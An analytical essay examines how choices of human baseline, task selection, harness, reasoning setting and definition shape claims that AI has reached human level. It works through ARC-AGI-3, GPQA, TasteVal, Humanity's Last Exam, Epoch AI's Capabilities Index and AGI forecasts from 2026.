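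Since April, a machine has been able to score 100 percent without matching the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize writes that a perfect score means it has matched or beaten it. For example, if a machine earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and the baseline for the last level is 20 moves, it can take 25 moves on that level and still score 100 percent for the game. Under the paper's equation, it could take 45 moves and get the same score.

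To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that uses more than five times the baseline's moves on a level. People had a time limit but no limit on moves. The cutoff keeps a model that explores slowly at first, but would then play well, from reaching the later levels, where most of the credit is. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible because a model that slow would earn at most 4 percent for the level, but that reasoning covers only the level where the model is stopped.

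### Objections and Chollet's reply

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 most often objected to its opening headline, which compared 100 percent for people with less than 1 percent for AI. They pointed out that the first number means somebody finished every game, while the second is an efficiency score that counts unfinished levels as zero. They also objected that the baseline at the time was the second-best player rather than an average one, that squaring the efficiency ratio exaggerates any shortfall, and that the participants had chosen to join a puzzle study.

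While the second-best rule still applied, Chollet replied in an online discussion that many testers were unemployed or underemployed. He said ARC Prize had hired regular people, whereas other benchmarks compare machines to people with doctorates. He called the baseline very achievable because even the best first-time player needed many more moves than an ideal solution, and he expected most of his readers to beat it.

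This answers the complaint about recruitment fairly well, but not the objection to the headline. An ordinary person who comes second out of ten has not produced an ordinary result. Whether a technically minded reader would beat the baseline also doesn't show how the people in San Francisco did.

In March 2026 the objection made little practical difference. If the average tester would score 48 percent, the fair comparison was 48 against less than 1, which is still an enormous gap. It began to matter when machines improved. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent in the Standard harness is above 48 and below 100, so one could report that it had passed the average person or that it hadn't reached human level. (The 48 percent comes from the easier public games, so the average person would probably score lower on the ones Astra played.)

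Critics also complained that the scale hides superhuman play. Scores are capped at 115 percent per level and 100 percent per game, so a machine twice as efficient as the median player gets the same score as one slightly more efficient than that player. This is acceptable in a test of whether machines have caught up with people, but measuring how far ahead they are requires comparing move counts.

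### When the baseline comes from experts

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search wouldn't give away the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human baselines as 65 percent for experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, and 34 percent for skilled people from other fields. The second group scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average.

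The expert score rises to 74 percent when mistakes that the experts identified in hindsight are discounted. A model that scores 70 percent is therefore above the experts' unadjusted score but below their adjusted one. The adjusted score may be a reasonable estimate of what careful experts know, but comparing it with a model's score would require reviewing the model's wrong answers just as leniently.

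Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection makes faulty questions less likely, but the checkers' answers can't serve as a baseline because they score 100 percent by construction. Experts answered 65 percent of the full set correctly. If all the questions were equally hard and the experts' errors were random, two experts would both be right on about 42 percent of the questions, and a new expert would still score about 65 percent on those. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a new expert would probably do better than that on Diamond, but the only way to find out how much better is to test new experts. The non-experts' 34 percent on the full set doesn't carry over to Diamond either, because Diamond leaves out the questions that most of them could answer.

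In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave their experts much better conditions. The benchmark tests how well a person or model chooses experiments. Each participant works on a problem in AI development by describing experiments, which a separate AI assistant programs and runs. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks, some from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same computing budget, deadline and assistant, and the people were not allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results.

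At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable result, which the paper reports as a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's figure is an average of six runs per task, so the comparison sets the best expert attempt against the model's average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify this kind of mismatch. Here it puts the model at a disadvantage, which makes the claim that the model beat the experts more convincing.

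The baseline depends on which two or three specialists took each task. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated their interval by resampling the tasks and the runs, and another group of experts could move the result further. The best attempts on different tasks came from different people, so no single expert set the whole standard.

One can compare such rules by how good the chosen person is likely to be. If n people are drawn at random from a population, the k-th best outperforms, on average, a fraction (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) of that population.

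| Baseline | Person chosen | Expected share of the population who do worse |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, old rule | Second of 10 | 82% |
| ARC-AGI-3, present rule, 5 of 10 complete the level | Third of 10 | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-3, present rule, all 10 complete it | Sixth of 10 | 45% |
| TasteVal, 3 experts on a task | Best of 3 | 75% |
| TasteVal, 2 experts on a task | Best of 2 | 67% |

On a level that half the players complete, ARC Prize's "median" player and TasteVal's "best" expert rank about equally high within their own groups. ARC Prize's group is people who come to a test centre in San Francisco, and TasteVal's is specialists in AI research.

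## How the choice of benchmarks changes the estimated distance to human level

Suppose a group of people and a machine attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Each passes 900, and their failures are unrelated, so people are as likely to pass a task that the machine failed as any other task. Both pass 810 tasks and both fail 10. That leaves 90 tasks that only the people pass and 90 that only the machine passes. The two have the same score on the whole collection, but a benchmark built from either set of 90 would put them 100 percentage points apart.

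| Tasks kept | Number | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those the machine fails | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Those people pass | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| Those people pass and the machine fails | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Those people fail and the machine passes | 90 | 0% | 100% |

All of these scores are accurate, and an honest benchmark maker could end up with any row. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell how many tasks the maker rejected.

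Real failures probably overlap more than this, because tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines. If people also failed 60 of the 100 tasks that the machine fails, they would pass only the other 40. Such tasks would be harder to find, but a benchmark made of those 40 would still show a gap of 100 points.

### How benchmark makers select tasks

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, in January 2025. They tested each submitted question on leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. They also offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, which gave contributors a good reason to look for things models couldn't do.

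The filter helps explain why leading models scored below 10 percent when the test came out. A model might always answer 60 of 100 submitted questions correctly, get another 20 right half the time and never get the last 20, for an average score of 70 percent. The filter removes the 60 easy questions and about 10 of the uncertain ones. On the remaining 30, the same model will get about 5 right, or 17 percent. Another model that is no better overall, but whose failures are unrelated, would score about 70 percent on those 30 questions and appear to be a major advance. Real models share many failures, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it can make early progress on a filtered test look faster than it is.

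The filter also raises the share of faulty questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80 percent of the rest. The filter passes all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5 to 21 percent before reviewers see the questions. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that around 30 percent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2 percent.

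ARC Prize selects puzzles for human success as well as machine failure. This resembles the fourth row of the table, but the condition is much weaker than requiring everyone to pass. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that, for version 2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle and only two had to solve it.

Developers and evaluators also stop using tests that models have saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the familiar recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. That recipe combined text-only questions, easily graded answers, and tasks that experts can do within several hours and do better than machines. Retiring each saturated test is sensible, but together these decisions can change the apparent distance to human level. Suppose people score 90 percent on each of ten tests, while a machine scores 100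 percent on eight and 50 percent on two. Both average 90 percent. Once evaluators retire the eight saturated tests, the machine is 40 points behind on the remaining two, although its abilities haven't changed.

The choice of test cases can also favour the machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and people, discusses a system that correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. The cases came from a journal that picks them for being extreme, and the doctors were generalists who could neither search online nor ask a colleague. A test made of cases that most doctors fail to diagnose comes close to what the last row of the table describes.

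Changing the time limit can reverse the result even when the tasks stay the same. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research engineering tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

### Tests meant to find gaps

Makers of hard benchmarks are trying to find what machines still can't do, not to measure the average distance between people and machines. ARC Prize, for example, says the purpose of its series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Tasks that machines already do well are of little use for that purpose, so it is reasonable to leave them out.

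Epoch AI argues on practical grounds for new tests that show where models still struggle. AI systems still fail at many complete real-world jobs, and researchers want to know why. One possible cause is that the systems can't reason through the problems they meet along the way, but a reasoning test on which every model scores 98 percent can't help researchers check this. Epoch AI suggests changing one feature of the earlier test design at a time, for example by adding pictures or using work that only a human judge can grade.

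Gaps between models and people can still be easy to find. In one example, Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. Top models scored around 40 percent. The staff had no strong human baseline, but their informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The test shows that models are weak at matching real objects to drawings, but not how common such weaknesses are, because the staff went looking for one.

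Epoch AI also recommends tasks beyond human ability, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Humans score zero on these by design, so, like the tests that models fail, they are useless for measuring the average distance to human level.

The defence justifies the benchmark but not every claim people base on its scores. When every leading model scored below 1 percent at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's creators said this showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize can support this claim about distance with Chollet's theory that intelligence consists of learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently. If the theory is right, a test of that ability measures intelligence itself rather than one weakness picked from many. Someone who rejects the theory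 can still accept that the games exposed a serious weakness, but has no reason to treat the score as a measure of the overall gap.

### One model on three versions of the same test

In the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had results on all three versions of ARC-AGI. The human figures below are averages from the studies described earlier, and they cover somewhat different sets of puzzles than Gemini's results do.

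| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | about 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 62–75%, depending on the count |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% | about 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |

Chollet helped design all three tests, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. A writer could have used the first row to report that the model was far above the average person, or the last to report that it had made almost no progress toward human level. The average of its three scores, 58 percent, means very little because the first two versions count correct answers and the third scores efficiency. On the third, the model could have completed some early levels but earned almost nothing for them because it wasted many moves, so its score of 0.37 percent doesn't mean that it could finish 1 game in 270.

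The versions also differ in how long developers had known about them. Version 1 had been public since 2019, and models' training had probably included examples of its format. Version 3 was new and interactive. The Version 1 score may therefore overstate how well the model handled unfamiliar problems in general, and the Version 3 score partly reflects a harness that suited few models. Neither problem explains the difference of almost 98 points between the scores.

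### From half a percent to 99.9

The gap on version 3 closed within six months. The table gives scores on that version's semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but shows to the companies whose models it tests.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | about 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
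| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the spring result and a score of 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than the model that led in March. Someone who extrapolated from the first few months would have expected almost no progress.

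ARC Prize offers a likely reason for the sudden rise. It found an almost binary pattern in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more moves than people even in games they could finish. Given the pattern it found, one improvement in a model's ability to work out rules can raise its score on a game from near zero to near 100. If many games need roughly the same level of that ability, they will become solvable at about the same time. A score of 0.5 percent would then show that models were below that level, but not how far below.

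#### One model with scores from 8 to 95 percent

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol alone had a wide range of results on the benchmark. The first two rows differ because the public games are easier than the semi-private ones.

| Games | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| Public | Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Public | Reasoning kept and history condensed | 38.3% |
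| Public | Schema harness, with second attempts | 95.35% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the last result, obtained with the Schema harness described earlier. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 98.98 percent. ARC Prize has not verified either figure.

Zeng and colleagues also used a rule that favours high scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 percent on a game, they ran the game again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. A model that has an 80 percent chance of solving any game perfectly, and otherwise scores zero, would average 80 percent with one attempt and 96 percent (1 − 0.2²) with a second attempt after each failure. ARC Prize's human players had one attempt at each game, so the comparison with people is uneven. But the rule can't explain most of the improvement over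 13.3 percent, because a model with a 13.3 percent chance of solving each game would reach only about 25 percent with two attempts.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that developers built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, even though these differ between companies, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost. By this standard, only the 38.3 percent result is fair, but both it and the 95.35 percent result are evidence about what the model can do with help. A company would normally build software for the particular job it wants a model to do, so it may find the higher figure more informative.

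### What OpenAI and ARC Prize concluded from Astra

OpenAI declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a news conference on 3 September. He said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, posted that AGI had arrived. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* contrasts Huang's claim with OpenAI's restraint, saying that the company never called Astra AGI. Brockman's remark, though hedged, weakens that contrast.

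ARC Prize accepted that Astra had passed people by the benchmark's own measure but did not call it AGI. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used an average of 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the human baseline. Both organisations therefore agree that the gap on these games has closed. Brockman took this as a sign that general intelligence had arrived. ARC Prize treated it as a reason to look for another gap, and said its next benchmarks might test open-ended invention or whether an AI system can improve itself.

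ARC Prize said when it launched version 3 of its benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. Its position is still open to the complaint that a new test will always replace one that a machine passes. Its observational definition of AGI requires that nobody can find a task that only people can do, and tests that look for such tasks can show that machines fall short of the definition but can't quite show that they meet it.

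Astra's score also depended on which run OpenAI reported. According to Live Science, a draft that OpenAI sent to news organisations gave 98.6 percent, and the published announcement gave 99.9. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who research AI at Stanford, linked the changing figures in the announcement to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of the best score. ARC Prize's results suggest that this particular change came from reporting a different reasoning setting, since Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at "high", one or two settings lower.

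| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Picking the best of the six settings makes little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where they average 98.3 percent. In the Standard harness they average 44.7 percent, and the best setting scores 18 points higher. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48 percent, which is between the Standard results for medium and high effort. The comparison is rough because that estimate is for the easier public games, but the same model in the same harness could score above or below the average person depending on the effort setting.

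OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, though users complained of failures. That score would be a gain of 0.1 points over the previous model in a setup like the Provider Adapter, but a gain of 37 points in the Standard harness. The same model scored 72.2 percent on HLE-Diamond, so a journalist that month could report either a perfect score or many wrong answers, depending on the benchmark.

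### An old score in a new chart

Scores also mislead when newer models have surpassed them. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) sorts tests by whether AI has passed the human baseline. It places ARC-AGI-2 among the tests where people still lead, with a best AI score of 4.9 percent. By that month, the best score ARC Prize had verified was 92.5 percent.

Margondai and colleagues correctly say in their text that leading systems scored under 5 percent when the benchmark came out in 2025. They add, citing ARC Prize (2025), that the best commercial systems were still far below the human baseline at the end of that year. But by then the top entry in ARC Prize's competition had reached 24 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 37.6 percent, and Poetiq's system 54 percent. The chart's figure was therefore out of date according to a source the paper cites.

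According to a note under the chart, the values are taken from the cited sources. The paper also warns readers to treat the chart as a snapshot that will go out of date, because several gaps had narrowed or closed while the team was writing. It gives no specific reason for leaving the ARC-AGI-2 score at its 2025 value, and it treats GPQA, a graduate-level science test, differently, pairing the experts' score from 2023 with an AI score from December 2024.

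| Benchmark | Human figure | Best AI at release | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 65% (experts) | 39% | 87.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 62% (all recorded attempts) | 4.9% | 92.5% (July 2026) |

People lead on both benchmarks if we use the machine scores from each benchmark's release, but the machine leads on both if we use the later scores. Its later ARC-AGI-2 score of 92.5 percent is above the highest human average for that test, 75 percent. The chart shows a contrast between the two tests because it uses the later score for GPQA and the release score for ARC-AGI-2. One can still argue that people lead on ARC-AGI-2 by comparing the machine with a panel that solved every puzzle, but that is a different baseline from the average person, and the gap would be 7.5 points instead of 95.

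The same chart uses an assumed human baseline of 100 percent for two other tests. One covers office work in a simulated software company, where the best agents completed about 30 percent of tasks, and the other covers household chores, where robots succeeded at 12 percent. Margondai and colleagues explain that people routinely do such tasks. That's reasonable for folding laundry, but an office worker in an unfamiliar company would not finish every task, so the true gap in office work is probably smaller than the chart shows.

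None of this refutes the paper's main conclusion that AI's abilities are uneven. The robots' results and the evidence on long projects both support it. But a chart of uneven abilities is only useful if its scores come from about the same date. Otherwise, a low score may reflect an outdated result rather than a missing ability.

### What combining benchmarks fixes

If a single benchmark can mislead this badly, the natural remedy is to combine many. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues warned against relying on small selections. They used common collections of tasks in language, vision and other areas to show that the ranking of competing methods can change substantially with the choice of tasks. A method may therefore win partly because the popular tasks happened to suit it. They also argued that benchmarks steer research, since work that scores well on popular tasks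 attracts more attention.

Including or excluding a single test can reverse a ranking. If a machine scores 90, 80 and 40 percent on three tests and a group of people scores 70, 70 and 75, the people have the higher average, 71.7 to 70. Without the third test, the machine leads by 15 points. The choice of tests therefore determines whether the machine is above human level.

A plain average needs every system to have taken every test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is from the same table of scores. It uses an S-shaped curve much like the one METR fits to task lengths:

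expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI fixed the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If two hypothetical benchmarks both had an a of 0.15, a model with capability 150 would score 82 percent on the one with difficulty 140 and 18 percent on the one with difficulty 160. Both scores reflect the same capability, so a reader who saw only one could conclude that the model was very strong or very weak.

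This solves the problem of retired tests. A hard new benchmark gets a high difficulty, so a low score on it doesn't lower a model's rating, and old scores still help connect older models with newer ones. One unusual test also has less influence among dozens of others. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

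The index doesn't show how far Astra is from human level, however, because the scale has no human point on it. Adding one would be difficult because different tasks are hard for people and for models, so a single number for human capability would depend on which tests went into it. Suppose a science test has difficulty 130 and a set of unfamiliar games has difficulty 160, again with a at 0.15. If the average person scores 30 percent on the science test and 50 percent on the games, the formula gives that person about 124 from the science test, well below GPT-5, and 160 from the games, well above it.

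Combining tests also can't correct a bias that most of them share. In the example of 1,000 tasks, people score 90 percent and the machine scores 0 on the tasks that the machine fails. Averaging that benchmark with one made from all the tasks gives the machine 45 percent and people 90. Adding more benchmarks built in the same way would make the average more stable but no more accurate. An index of text-based tests leaves out sight and movement however many tests it contains, and it keeps the errors caused by every wrong answer key and unsuitable harness in those tests.

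The same release can look very different on an index and on a single test. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score, although Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness. Astra had improved in some areas but got worse in others, including customer support and reasoning over long documents. At the time, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. After Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index on 7 September, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53, probably because of the change in the index rather than a change in either model. Combining benchmarks in an index reduces the influence of each one, but someone still has to choose and weight them.

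### Forecasts that use different definitions

Forecasts of AGI raise the same problem, because each one needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions. One, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The other, on the "first general AI system", sets harder tests, including passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound and using a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

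| Forecast (2026) | Median date |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July) | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (July) | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May) | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May) | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they come from similar groups of about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. A question with several requirements resolves only when a system meets all of them, so a slow field such as robotics can make the date later even if everyone expects rapid progress in language and mathematics.

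The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their forecasts were three years apart. Because they used the same definition, the gap reflects different expectations about progress. The gap between the experts' date and the later Metaculus date is much larger, at 18 years, but those two forecasts differ in who made them, the definition used and the month, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

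The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median chance of that, by its definition of AGI, was 80 percent. For a single forecaster with these views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent only later, when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The gap between the institute's forecast and an unconditional one is therefore wider than the table suggests.

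Researchers could separate the two sources of disagreement by asking the same people about several definitions. Suppose they got these answers:

| Forecaster | Modest definition | Demanding definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2035 |
| Ben | 2032 | 2040 |

Changing the definition moves each person's date by seven or eight years. Under the same definition, Ana's and Ben's dates are four or five years apart because they expect different rates of progress. If a journalist asked Ana only about the modest definition and Ben only about the demanding one, they would seem to disagree by 12 years.

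All four forecasts in the earlier table predate the release of Astra, so they may have changed. Even for the newest models, estimates can range from "almost there" to decades away depending on how the definition is worded. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defined as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. The institute's definition requires performance at the 90th percentile instead of matching "most experts," and in every mainly non-physical occupation instead of "most tasks." A system that outperformed nearly all professionals in 95 of 100 such occupations could meet Mollick's definition but would fail the institute's because of the other five.
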